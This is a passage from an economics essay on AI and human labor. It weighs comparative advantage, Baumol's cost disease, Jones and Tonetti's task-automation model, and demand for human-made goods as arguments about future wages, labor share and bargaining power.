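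David Oks put the principle at the center of a 2026 essay on why he does not worry about AI job loss. In a passage quoted in *Don’t trust the robots, even if they won’t steal your job*, he writes that "labor substitution is about comparative advantage, not absolute advantage". His test is whether a person working with AI produces more than AI alone. Today that is often true, because somebody has to tell a coding agent what the company or its customers want. The cook in the example will always pass this test, since she adds ten meals a day however good AI becomes, but she would pass it whether she earned $500 a day or ten cents.

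A researcher who works on gradual disempowerment made much the same objection in *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*. The researcher argues that Oks could be right about production and pay could still fall, with the owners of AI taking most of the gains. The researcher also treats comparative advantage as if it required workers to know something that AI does not. A reader replied that the principle holds even if AI is better at everything, but agreed that wages could fall to almost any level. This reader thinks what matters is whether wages fall faster than the prices of the things people want.

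Comparative advantage gives some support to the claim that people will find work. *Five misunderstandings about AI’s labor impacts* argues that in an efficient labor market, wages fall until somebody wants to hire, so cheap AI would lower pay before it caused lasting unemployment. People may still stop working if they value benefits or free time more than the wage. *Why AI Advancements May Push Some Workers Out of the Labor Force* (Leukhina, 2026) starts from a simple model of comparative advantage, so the principle is compatible with people giving up work.

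### More AI and the wage

How close the cook's pay comes to a tenth of an AI-day depends on how much AI there is for each person:

| Supply of AI | Who writes reports | Who cooks | Daily wage in AI-days | Daily wage in reports | Daily wage in meals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | AI and people | People | 1/100 | 1 | 10 |
| Moderate | AI | People | Between 1/100 and 1/10 | Between 1 and 10 | 10 |
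| Plentiful | AI | AI and people | 1/10 | 10 | 10 |

When AI is scarce, some people still have to write reports, and they must earn as much as cooks do. A person can cook ten meals in the time it takes to write one report, so a report costs as much as ten meals. As AI takes over report writing, reports become cheaper and a cook's pay buys more of them. This stops once there is enough AI to do some of the cooking too. An AI instance makes a report as quickly as a meal, so from then on the two cost the same, and adding more instances doesn't change how many reports or meals a cook's pay buys.

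Tabarrok relies on the rising part of this path. He argues that people and AI are imperfect substitutes, because perfect substitutes would exchange at the same rate in every task. He concludes that more AI increases what each person can add. The AI in the example fits his definition of an imperfect substitute, since it replaces a hundred report writers but only ten cooks. But more AI stops helping the cook once AI instances work beside her in the kitchen.

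The same thing happens in trade between a large country and a small one. The small country cannot meet all of the large one's demand, so the large one keeps making both products, and its own costs set their prices. Restrepo's AGI economy ends up in the large country's position because its compute grows without limit. His compute-equivalent wage corresponds to the bottom row of the table.

The cook does best in that row, where she receives all nine extra reports. But her share of income shrinks as compute grows, as in Restrepo's housing economy. With ten AI instances per person, she earns the equivalent of 10 meals out of 1,010, or 1 percent, whether an AI-day costs $5,000 or $1. Smith himself worries that people will resent a 10 percent raise if the owners of AI become quadrillionaires.

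Comparative advantage can also move from one job to another. If better robots let an AI instance cook 2,000 meals a day while it still wrote only 100 reports, the person would earn more by writing than by cooking. Her daily wage would fall from a tenth of an AI-day to a hundredth, which would buy twice as many meals as before but only a tenth as many reports. Smith gives the example of medicine passing from people to AI and back within ten years, during which medical schools would have declined.

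### Copying AI workers

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, a response to Smith, argues that the principle of comparative advantage rests on simplifying assumptions that break down in unfamiliar conditions. A reader commenting on *What About The Horses?* points out that arguments from comparative advantage usually make one important assumption of this kind, that the number of workers is fixed.

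The professor has to choose between teaching and the assembly line because there is only one of her, but an AI company that wants both reports and meals can run another instance. Suppose reports sell for $50 each, so an AI-day brings in $5,000, and another instance costs $1 a day in chips, robots and electricity. Each new copy then makes a profit of $4,999 a day, so companies will keep adding copies until competition pushes the price of an AI-day down to about $1. The opportunity cost of AI's time has then fallen to the cost of another copy, and the most a cook can earn falls from $500 to ten cents.

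Smith's argument that demand will keep the price up runs into this problem. *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* describes it as a conflict between two well-supported ideas. One is that an economy always finds valuable work for more workers, which suggests that AI labor will stay expensive. The other is that manufacturers learn to make popular products more cheaply, which suggests that it will become cheap. The price at any moment depends on whether demand or supply is growing faster. The essay puts the cost of running AGI at well under $0.10 an hour, a guess that rests on an estimate of the brain's computing power. At ten cents an hour, a 24-hour AI-day would cost $2.40 and the cook could earn at most 24 cents.

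Smith's best reply is that compute may stay scarce because of bottlenecks other than energy. As evidence, he cites Rock's law, which says that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But a more expensive factory can still make cheaper compute. If its cost doubles every four years and its output of compute doubles every two, the price of compute halves every four years. *Five misunderstandings* adds that AI systems that reason at length before answering could be expensive to run, but also acknowledges that the price of any given level of ability has generally fallen.

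Compute could well stay scarce for years while factories and power stations catch up with demand, and wages could be high in the meantime. A permanent shortage is less plausible, because something would have to stop people from investing in more compute even though an AI-day that costs $1 to supply sells for $5,000.

In his new preface, Smith presents the essay as a case for some legal limit on data centers, mainly so that AI does not take the energy and land that people need. A strict enough limit would keep the price of an AI-day at $5,000 and the cook's wage at $500. It would also make the owners of existing AI very rich. With ten AI instances for each person, they would take in $50,000 a day for every $500 a worker earned.

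### Land, energy and wages below subsistence

If cooking required only labor, a cook could live on a wage of ten cents a day. Competition would push the price of a meal down to one cent, so the cook could buy ten meals a day, the same number as when an AI-day cost $5,000 and a meal cost $50.

Suppose a meal also needs $2 of ingredients, which take land and energy to produce. At $5,000 an AI-day, a meal costs $52, and the cook's $500 buys more than nine meals. At $1 an AI-day, a meal costs $2.01, and her ten cents buys a twentieth of one. Cheap AI pushes wages below subsistence only if the things people need require an input that AI does not make cheap.

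A large AI workforce could make land more expensive as well. Tabarrok describes a model by Matthew Barnett in which AI workers are perfect substitutes for people, so adding them is like increasing the population. Wages fall at first and then recover as investors add capital, provided nothing else is in short supply. For much the same reason, a country can take in many more workers without becoming poorer.

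Because land is limited, wages do not fully recover. In a Cobb-Douglas economy where landowners receive 5 percent of income, a hundredfold increase in both workers and capital leaves the average wage, measured in goods of all kinds, only 21 percent lower. But rents rise 79-fold, so a day's pay rents a hundredth as much land as before. Workers who own no land would go hungry unless farms could grow far more food on each acre.

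Smith takes this danger seriously. He notes that agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water and that nearby households sometimes run short. He also mentions colonial India, where many historians think growing cash crops made famine worse. He expects most governments to step in before AI's demand for energy starves anyone. That is plausible, but it is a separate argument from comparative advantage.

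Comparative advantage does not ensure a living wage even now. Charles Dillon points out in *On comparative advantage and AGI* that it determines who should do which task, not what they earn for it. About a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished, and a billion cannot afford a healthy diet. Their poverty has causes such as a lack of capital, rather than competition from better workers, but the chance to trade with richer countries has not been enough to end it.

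Horses are the usual warning that comparative advantage may not protect human wages. They had a comparative advantage in something, yet their number has fallen by 40 percent worldwide since 1890 and by 90 percent in Europe, according to Dillon. Smith explains that horses needed city land and human care, and that motor vehicles made better use of both. Tabarrok thinks people are in a stronger position because engines beat horses by about the same margin at everything, whereas AI's lead over people varies from task to task. Tabarrok also argues that a farmer can earn more by driving a tractor, while a horse cannot drive one. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Why Humans Are Probably Not Headed for the Glue Factory* also rejects the analogy, but accepts that its logic would be straightforward if AI were a perfect substitute for human labor. The tractor helps the farmer only until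 a machine can drive it just as cheaply, so Tabarrok's reply is convincing for AI that still needs people but much less convincing for AGI.

### The cost of employing a person

The calculations so far assume that the wage is the only cost of employing a worker. *Five misunderstandings* points out that chimpanzees must have a comparative advantage in something, but nobody employs them because training and communicating with them would cost more than their work is worth. Duvenaud made the same point about 12-year-olds.

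Suppose a cook does a tenth as much work in a day as an AI-run robot, and needs $20 a day of kitchen space, insurance and safety equipment that the robot does not. If a day of the robot's work costs $5,000, her day's work is worth $500 and she can earn $480. If it costs $1, her work is worth ten cents, and an employer would lose $19.90 a day even if she worked for free.

AI could reduce some of these costs by supervising her. If supervision took a hundredth of an AI-day, she would lose a tenth of her pay, whatever the price of AI. If it took more than a tenth of an AI-day, perhaps because she was slow and made mistakes that AI had to correct, supervising her would use more AI time than her cooking saved. No employer would then hire her at any wage, even if an AI-day cost $5,000, because comparative advantage does not guarantee that the gain from trade exceeds the cost of trading.

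People whom AI companies would not employ could still cook and write for one another, as in Restrepo's zone without AGI, if they had the land, kitchens and tools.

### The omission in the disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues should have discussed comparative advantage, since it is among the first objections an economist will raise. It rules out the simplest version of their argument, in which AI becomes better at everything and people therefore have nothing left to sell. As long as compute is scarce, it also weakens the inference from a falling labor share to lost buying power, because a cook who earns $500 a day can buy a great deal even if she receives only 1 percent of total income.

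The omission does little damage to the claim about the labor share, because Smith's hopeful case depends on expensive AI, and the people who own expensive AI collect most of the income. Comparative advantage also gives little protection against absolute disempowerment, which depends on whether people can afford land and energy. The fact that AI can be copied is a better answer than Duvenaud's point about the trouble of employing people, because it explains why human work would not stay worth $500 a day. Employers would put up with a good deal of trouble for work worth that much.

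Comparative advantage can protect workers' wages without protecting their influence, which supports the disempowerment argument. Suppose AI is only moderately plentiful and a meal sells for half as much as a report. A cook then earns the equivalent of five reports a day. If she strikes, her employer has to replace her with AI time that could have written ten reports, and so loses five reports for each day she is out. Once AI is plentiful enough to be used for cooking as well, her pay rises to ten reports a day, which equals the cost of replacing her. Her employer then loses nothing when she strikes, even if she earns $500 a day.

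## Baumol's cost disease and bottleneck tasks

The cook loses her bargaining power once AI works beside her in the kitchen, but workers are in a much stronger position when the economy needs something that AI cannot do at all. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol explained why such work becomes more expensive as everything else becomes cheaper to produce, an effect now called Baumol's cost disease. Some economists expect it to keep growth moderate for decades, and perhaps to keep the labor share high, even if AI improves very quickly.

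### Baumol's argument

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divides the economy into two sectors. Output per hour of work rises steadily in the progressive sector, which is mainly manufacturing, and only occasionally in the other. Air conditioner buyers don't care how many hours of labor went into the product, so manufacturers can keep cutting those hours. But parents judge a school partly by how many pupils share a teacher, and performing a half-hour horn quintet takes a total of two and a half hours of musicians' time, however good technology gets.

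Suppose wages are $20 an hour, an air conditioner takes ten hours of labor, and a quintet performance takes 2.5. The air conditioner costs $200 and the performance costs $50. If manufacturing productivity and wages everywhere both grow by 2 percent a year for 50 years, an hour of labor will cost about $54. The air conditioner will take only 3.7 hours of labor, so it will still cost $200, but the performance will still take 2.5 hours and will cost about $135.

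The outcome depends on demand. If customers keep spending the same fraction of their budgets on each product, the slow sector's output shrinks relative to the fast sector's. Baumol thought this had already happened to stately homes and was happening to theaters. If people instead want the two products in constant proportions, workers have to move into the slow sector. If that sector starts with half of all workers, its share of the workforce reaches 73 percent after 50 years and 88 percent after 100. Growth in total output slows from 1 percent a year at the start to about 0.5 percent after 50 years and 0.2 percent after 100.

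Cost disease makes no worker poorer, because the quintet's performance costs two and a half hours' wages at both dates. But people whose incomes lag behind average wages do find it harder to afford, a problem that *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* examines.

Baumol's evidence consisted of examples such as retailing, higher education and city budgets. He wrote that he had checked the data behind them but did not present any. Retailing has turned out to be a poor example. In the data used in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), total factor productivity in US retail rose by 1.7 percent a year between 1987 and 2017, the same rate as in car manufacturing. *Structural Change within the Services Sector, Baumol's Cost Disease* (Sen, 2020) finds that the disease accounts for only a small part of the slowdown in productivity growth, because some services improve quickly and can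 substitute for other products. The mechanism is sound, but activities where productivity grows slowly today may not stay slow, so it is risky to use them to predict which work AI will leave to people.

### Two tasks that need each other

In Baumol's model, musicians' pay rises because they could otherwise work in a factory. If AI ran the factories, musicians would lose that alternative, and their pay would depend on how much other people were willing to spend on music. Newer versions of the argument therefore rely on the elasticity of substitution between tasks being below one, so that an abundance of one task makes the others more valuable.

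Suppose output requires an amount a of one task, which machines do, and an amount b of another, which people do. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, the CES formula becomes

output = 1/(1/a + 1/b)

and each task's share of income is output divided by the amount of that task.

| Stage | First task | Second task | Output | Total wages | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1, by people | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% |
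| Better machines | 100 | 1, by people | 0.99 | 0.98 | 99% |
| Machines learn the second task | 100 | 10, of which people do 1 | 9.09 | 0.83 | 9% |
| Machines do nearly all of both | 100 | 100, of which people do 1 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.5% |

In the second row, machines do a hundred times as much as before, but output less than doubles. Output could never exceed 1, however good machines became at the first task. Nearly all the income goes to people, whose wages almost quadruple.

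In the third row, the second task is still the bottleneck and accounts for 91 percent of income. But machines now do nine-tenths of the task, so they receive nine-tenths of that income. By the last row, output has grown to a hundred times its original level, while wages have returned to their original level.

Workers also gain influence from a bottleneck, but not from comparative advantage. A strike by all workers would reduce output to zero in the second row, but by 0.83 units in the third, almost exactly what the strikers would have earned. Between the second row and the third, people lose most of their bargaining power along with most of their income share.

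### Free software and cheap computers

The economist Charles Jones applies this reasoning to AI. In slides for a talk, Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, asks what would happen if the United States had infinite software today. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, and he concludes that the country would be just 2 percent richer. Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti derive the general rule. If a group of tasks earns a share s of income and machines become infinitely productive at them, then

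new output/old output = (1/(1 − s))^(ε/(1 − ε))

where ε is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The result depends heavily on that elasticity:

| Elasticity | Gain if s is 2% (software) | Gain if s is one-third | Gain if s is one-half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited |

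Jones and Tonetti roughly estimate the share of all cognitive work at one-third, or half of what labor earns. They report a gain of 18 percent at an elasticity of 0.3, but the formula gives 19 percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarizes Jones's essay and was written by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay. It puts cognitive work at half of all inputs and the gain at 19 percent, which matches an elasticity of 0.2.

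The software example assumes that software will do only what it does now, but AI lets software do other things, which raises s. At an elasticity of 0.3, infinite productivity in 95 percent of the economy would multiply output by 3.6, and the gain would become infinite only if productivity in the remaining 5 percent did too. The example is a good argument against expecting cheap code alone to transform the economy, but it has little bearing on AI that can also do accounting, run warehouses and drive trucks.

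Jones's other piece of evidence is the income that computers earn for their owners. In US private business, this rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent of value added during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Computers spread everywhere, but their price fell faster than their quantity rose, as one would expect with an elasticity below one. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) cites this as a reason to doubt that all income will go to AI and none to labor, since AI could be everywhere and still earn little because it is so cheap.

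This is decent evidence about what happens to the income of a technology that improves very quickly, but weak evidence about what happens to workers. Between 2000 and 2023, while computers' share fell, the capital share in private business rose from 33 to 42 percent on Jones and Tonetti's figures. The income that did not go to computers evidently did not all go to labor, and cheap AI could likewise enrich the owners of whatever remains scarce.

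### Automation since 1950

The March 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's paper uses past automation to estimate how much bottlenecks hold back growth. It builds on the model Jones developed with Aghion and other colleagues. In the paper's model, output comes from a fixed set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between them. People and machines can each improve at different rates in different tasks.

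Firms in this model switch a task to machines at the moment when a machine and a person cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to output. The gain comes afterward, because the task now improves at the speed of machines. If machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, a machine that only breaks even today will be about twice as productive relative to a person in 20 years. For the economy as a whole,

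productivity growth = baseline growth + capital share × (machines' rate of improvement − people's)

where baseline growth combines people's own improvement with general gains that affect every task.

The data for the whole private business sector come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and cover 1950 to 2023. Jones and Tonetti also study agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and computers, motor vehicles, retail and software from 1987 to 2017. These data do not show how fast machines improve at each task, so Jones and Tonetti infer it using an assumption and an unusual measurement.

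One assumption is that the tasks firms automate at any time use, on average, at least as much labor as the other tasks people still do. The argument for it is based on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. This implies that firms would first automate the tasks at which people are slow and expensive.

OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports on them, produced the automation estimates. It listed 100 or more essential tasks in each industry, then estimated how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By these estimates, machines did a third of private business tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, firms automated an average of 1.7 percent of the tasks still done by people.

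From these inputs, Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, while baseline growth was about zero. If machines had improved just as fast but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950, at least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, by their estimate. The economy would have resembled the second row of the two-task table, with excellent machines doing only work that was no longer scarce.

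That figure is sensitive to its assumptions, and Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and the paper preliminary. The minimum loss of growth is 57 percent with an elasticity of 0.1 and 134 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, in which case productivity would have fallen. If Deep Research overstated the rate of automation by a factor of two, the minimum gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the paper gives no figure for the lost growth. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI*, which summarizes a presentation the two gave in February 2026, reports that automation explained around half of growth. The claim that automation mattered a great deal is more credible than any particular percentage.

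The instructions to Deep Research also asked for tasks that existed in 1950 and still exist today. Jones and Tonetti treat an invention as a new way of doing an old task, so a satellite-guided tractor is a new way to till soil. This keeps the model simple, but their measure therefore cannot detect the new tasks for people that Acemoglu and Restrepo's reinstatement effect depends on.

### Two simulations of the future

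In Jones and Tonetti's model of future growth, output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They run the model once with machines improving as fast as they have in private business, and once with machines throughout the economy improving as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Private business | Computer industry |
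|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite around 2060 |

Income in the second column stays finite if some essential tasks always need people. Jones's slides from May 2026 raise projected growth in 2040 to 13 percent in the fast case and barely change the slow case. He summarizes his findings as showing that growth could explode, "but slowly".

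Labor's share of income depends on whether people are still needed for the last few tasks. If machines eventually do every task, the capital share goes to 100 percent. If 3 percent of tasks always require people, the capital share goes to zero, and growth falls to half a percent a year, the rate at which people improve. In a middle case, the fraction of tasks left to people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and the capital share settles at about 36 percent.

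In the private business simulation, growth follows almost the same path in all three cases for the next 75 years. An economist in 2090 could therefore be unable to tell from decades of growth statistics whether workers would eventually receive all the income or none of it.

### Whether AI will follow the old pattern

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. The blogger at Bayesian Investor replied in July 2026 that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at any of those tasks that the economy needs to grow, and expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

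The blogger mainly argues that AI began to learn in a general way about a decade ago, so progress on one task now carries over to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this. If machines kept taking over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the historical rate, it would take more than 170 years from 2023 for people's share to fall from 19 percent of tasks to 1 percent. Reaching 1 percent by 2040 would require a rate of about 17 percent a year.

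As evidence that this is possible, the blogger cites measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, showing that the length of tasks AI can complete is growing rapidly. Those tasks are mostly computer work, and extending the trend to wiring and nursing requires capable robots, which the blogger expects around the end of the decade. Jones's slides give self-driving cars as a reason for caution. The cars are still spreading city by city, more than 20 years after DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its 2005 race for them. But in his 2025 talk, Jones said that the case for profound change within 25 years had persuaded him.

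In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, which discusses an earlier version of the paper, Coey (2026) objects that all research in the model improves all machines according to one fixed pattern. Firms would instead aim their research at the bottlenecks, where they could earn the most. In the second row of the two-task table, whoever automates the human task can compete for 99 percent of the economy's income. Nottingham makes the closely related point that high wages give firms an incentive to automate.

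Part of the answer to this objection is in the historical data, since firms have always had good reason to automate expensive work, and 1.7 percent a year is the rate they achieved. The objection is much stronger when combined with another of Coey's, that AI may make research more productive. The model's measure of how quickly ideas become harder to find comes from a time when people did the research. The model also treats all ideas alike, so it cannot represent AI research that speeds up AI research in particular.

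Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third input alongside people and machines. This would change less than it seems to, because machines in the model are already perfect substitutes for people in any task they can do. The effect would depend on how many tasks the digital workers could take over. A more promising suggestion is to let people and machines do bottleneck tasks together. A nurse with better equipment could then care for more patients, which would ease the bottleneck without replacing the nurse.

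The elasticity of 0.3 is also open to dispute. It comes from studies of how easily capital has replaced labor, and Jones and Tonetti cite estimates between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these, since the estimates also include firms moving tasks from people to machines. This is a good defense of a value as low as 0.3 for past machines, but it can't show that the value will hold for AI. Some of the studies that Karabarbounis reviews find values above one even for the past.

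Bayesian Investor thinks the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining bottlenecks are not human labor. Slow gains in human productivity would then no longer limit growth, but a shortage of energy would limit output just as a shortage of nurses would. The blogger expects energy limits after 2030, so the forecast of 30 percent growth also requires energy supply to expand very quickly.

### Bottlenecks that are not people

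In an economy run largely by AI, some tasks would stay slow because machines could not yet do them, and others because the law reserved them for people or customers preferred a human. Restrepo's theorem implies that if compute keeps growing without limit, it eventually takes over all the work on which growth depends. Bottlenecks in physical inputs are harder to remove. Conversable Economist notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources, and that organizations and politics may also be slow to change. Some processes take time, such as finding out whether a drug still works after five years.

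Labor is the only input in Baumol's model, so the income from any slow activity has to go to workers. In the two-task formula, b could also stand for electricity, and 99 percent of income would then go to the owners of power stations. The theory predicts that scarce inputs will earn a lot, but whether human labor will be among them depends on what AI can do.

To see how much this matters, add electricity to the example as a third essential input, fixed at 1 unit:

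output = 1/(1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

With 100 units of machine work, 1 unit of human work and 1 unit of electricity, output is 0.50, and workers and the owners of electricity each receive about half. If machines then learn the human task and the total work done on it rises to 10 units, of which people still do 1, output rises to 0.90. The owners of electricity receive 90 percent of that output and workers receive 0.9 percent. Total wages fall by 97 percent, from 0.25 to 0.008.

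The same step in the economy without electricity cut wages by only 16 percent, because output grew ninefold and each person's work still added to it. When electricity limits output, extra work of any kind is nearly worthless. The example is deliberately harsh, since investors would build fewer machines if the returns were so low, and high electricity prices would lead to more power stations. But it connects the bottleneck argument to absolute disempowerment, because people are safest while their work is the only bottleneck and most exposed if it stops being one while something they need to live on remains scarce.

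### How gradual the loss would be

If machines kept taking over 1.7 percent of people's remaining tasks each year, the share of tasks done by people would fall from 19 percent in 2023 to about 8 percent in 2073. In Jones and Tonetti's middle case, labor's share of income would hardly change over that half century and would still be nearly two-thirds at the end.

A high labor share during that time would reflect real bargaining power, since employers would need workers and a strike would hurt them. But it would be a poor forecast of labor's future share. In the two-task example, labor's share peaks at 99 percent just before it drops to 9 percent. An economy with many bottlenecks would lose them at different times, which would spread out the fall. Even then, most of the fall may come late, as it does in Korinek and Suh's model.

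An average across workers also may not show which of them do the bottleneck tasks. Jones contrasts radiologists with Uber drivers. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more, since they do much besides read scans. A driver whose whole job is driving has no other tasks to fall back on if driving is automated. If former drivers cannot become radiologists or nurses, labor as a whole could earn a high share of income while many workers lose their pay and leverage.

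Balsinde's summary suggests that slow growth may give humanity time to deal with inequality and political problems before AI transforms the economy. But governments might feel little pressure to use that time, because wages and the labor share could look healthy throughout. Jones argues in his essay that bottlenecks slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harms, since breaking one link is enough to break a chain. For example, an AI system misused to hack banks could do great damage long before AI could run a kindergarten.

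Bottlenecks also do little to slow the delegation that worries Kulveit and colleagues. A hospital that could not do without its nurses might still let AI choose its suppliers, set its budget and plan its expansion. The nurses could win higher pay by threatening to leave, but that would not help anyone understand the hospital's decisions. "Gradual" therefore reasonably describes how tasks and decisions would pass to machines, but people could lose their wages and bargaining power much later and much faster, when AI learned the last tasks for which employers still needed them.

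## Whether demand for human-made goods keeps the labor share up

Even if AI learned every task, it could not supply human-intrinsic goods, which people value partly because a person makes or performs them. For example, someone who wants to hear a human cellist would not accept a robot's performance as the same product, even if the robot played perfectly. If people spend enough of their income on such goods, labor can keep a large share of income even after machines have removed every bottleneck in production.

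Two of the proofs that the labor share goes to zero assume conditions under which demand for human-made goods can't keep it up. Ray and Mookherjee assume that spending does not keep shifting toward things humans make. Restrepo assumes that a finite amount of computing power can do any kind of work, including work valued for its human touch, such as a therapist's.

### A mild taste for human work

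Philip Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, an essay that Forethought, a research organization, published in March 2026, shows how little it would take to keep the labor share high. Suppose each person consumes K units of machine-made goods and L units of human work, and gets satisfaction, or utility, of

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of utility and human work at most 1, so people could live well without any human work.

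In a competitive market, the price of each good is proportional to the utility of one more unit of it, which is 10e^−K for machine-made goods and e^−L for human work. Spending is price times quantity, so

labor's share of spending = Le^−L/(Le^−L + 10Ke^−K)

With human work fixed at one unit per person, the formula gives these results:

| Machine-made goods per person | Utility of one more unit of them | Labor's share of spending |
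|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.35 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 99% |

When the output of machine-made goods doubles from 5 to 10 units, the value of one more unit falls by a factor of about 150, so total spending on them falls sharply. The value of one more unit of human work stays the same.

More generally, labor's share rises if each doubling of machine-made goods adds less utility than the doubling before it, and falls if each adds more. In this function, doubling machine-made goods from 1 unit to 2 raises utility by 2.3, while doubling them from 5 to 10 raises it by only 0.07.

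Human work is also a luxury in this example. At the prices that hold when there are 5 units of machine-made goods per person, someone with a third of the average budget buys no human work. Someone with the average budget spends 52 percent of it on human work, and someone with ten times the average spends 81 percent.

### Why standard models miss it

Most growth models have a single output good that people can either consume or turn into machines, one for one, so adding a machine always means giving up the same amount of consumption. In such a model, labor keeps a high share of income only if people remain essential for making machines as well as consumer goods, which is hard to believe once robots can build robots.

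In Trammell's alternative, machines multiply on their own while their price falls relative to that of human work. In a 2026 podcast with Dwarkesh Patel, he imagined one robot turning into a hundred within a year. An investor who owned the first robot would then have a hundred, but might be able to buy only modestly more ballet performances with them.

The difference is large in an economy that mostly builds machines. Suppose there are 25 units of machines per person, of which 15 build more machines and 10 make consumer goods. If machines can switch between the two jobs, they must earn the same in both, and labor still receives about 97 percent of income. In a model with one output good, 60 percent of output would instead be investment, none of which would have to go to workers.

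Standard models usually assume that people divide their budgets in the same proportions however rich they become. Caselli and Manning, for example, make this assumption when they use one price index for everyone. It rules out luxuries, so rising incomes in these models cannot shift spending toward human work.

### Evidence from spending

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas uses the term "relational sector" for jobs in which the human is part of the product, including those of teachers, nurses, therapists and hotel staff as well as artists. He cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes more than 75 percent of past shifts between farming, manufacturing and services to rising incomes, and the rest to changing prices. US households in the top fifth by income spend about 4.3 times as much as those in the bottom fifth, and the ratio is much larger for restaurant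 meals, entertainment and education.

Imas and Graelin Mandel also had people bid for art prints. People valued a human-made print 44 percent more if it was the only copy, and an AI-generated print 21 percent more. This suggests that people value scarcity more when a person made the object. But art is a favorable case for human-made goods, and the experiment can't show how much people a hundred times richer would spend on nurses or teachers.

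Imas counts nearly 50 million US workers in relational sectors. Most of them would have their jobs today even if customers did not care whether a person did the work, because machines cannot yet do it. Trammell uses a much narrower measure, the arts, entertainment and recreation sector, which makes up 1.1 percent of US GDP. Wages in that sector make up less than 0.6 percent of GDP. The true size of human-intrinsic demand is probably in between. To measure it, Imas suggests asking customers what they would pay for the same service with and without a person. For example, a patient might pay extra for a human doctor to deliver a diagnosis even if machines did everything else. Imas says nobody has collected such data.

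The economist Joachim Hubmer has compared the opposing forces on the labor share using US data on 362 goods. As Trammell reports, Hubmer finds that capital goods have become cheaper relative to consumer goods, and that richer people spend more of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labor to produce. Both trends should have supported the labor share, but it fell anyway because technology made capital useful in more ways.

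Hubmer's work is the best evidence that technology can lower the labor share by more than a taste for labor-intensive goods raises it. But it covers goods that require a lot of labor, which are not necessarily goods that people want a human to make. The size of the fall in the labor share is also in dispute. In the conversation with Patel, Imas mentioned a paper by Atkinson that finds no fall once the accounting rules are held constant. If that is right, the effects of preferences and technology have roughly canceled out.

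### Scarce goods, contests and unlimited wants

Things other than human work are also in limited supply. Trammell lists natural beaches, historical artifacts, cleared flight paths for private jets, patented products and inventions that nobody can mass-produce yet. Mining alone accounts for 1.2 percent of US GDP, slightly more than arts and entertainment.

Demand for other scarce goods, such as beachfront, limits labor's share but doesn't take it to zero. If people valued a unit of beachfront and a unit of human work equally, and the supply of both stayed fixed at one unit per person, each would end up with half of all spending. Labor's share would approach zero only if other scarce goods kept multiplying or becoming more valuable.

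Contests such as lawsuits and wars could also absorb machines without limit, because each side tries to have more than the other. If a party's chance of winning a lawsuit depends on its share of all the legal work done, doubling everyone's legal work halves its price, and lawsuits keep the same share of spending. If evidence decides the case once both sides have spent enough, lawsuits' share of spending falls. If the largest army always wins, one more unit of weaponry stays equally valuable however big the armies get, and military spending could come to dominate the economy. Trammell treats the case where contests keep a constant share of spending as a natural central case. This would keep labor's share below 100 percent but wouldn't eliminate it. He gives no data on which kind of contest is most common.

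People who never run out of uses for machines are a bigger threat to the labor share. Trammell's example is a philanthropist who wants to create as many happy artificial minds as possible. If everyone has a use for machines that adds just 0.01 units of utility per machine, however many they already have, labor's share with 10 machines per person is 79 percent instead of 99. It falls to 27 percent with 100 machines per person and 3.5 percent with 1,000. So even where a mild taste for human work would otherwise bring the labor share close to 100 percent, a weaker but unlimited want for machines can bring it close to zero. Nobody has observed how people behave at such levels of abundance, so neither result is a forecast.

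People who always value more capital will save more than people who have had enough, so even a few of them could eventually own most of the wealth. Patel points to Mark Zuckerberg, who could pay himself large dividends but keeps most of his wealth invested in Meta. Imas replies that the very rich also want admiration, which is why industrialists built libraries, and that they will consume more if the return on capital falls. Trammell answers that people who want to accumulate forever already exist, but that their heirs have squandered the money or their foundations have spent it. His argument is convincing if fortunes can last, which depends on inheritance and ownership as well as tastes.

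### Limited time

Enjoying human work often takes time that people could spend on something else. Trammell changes the formula to allow for this:

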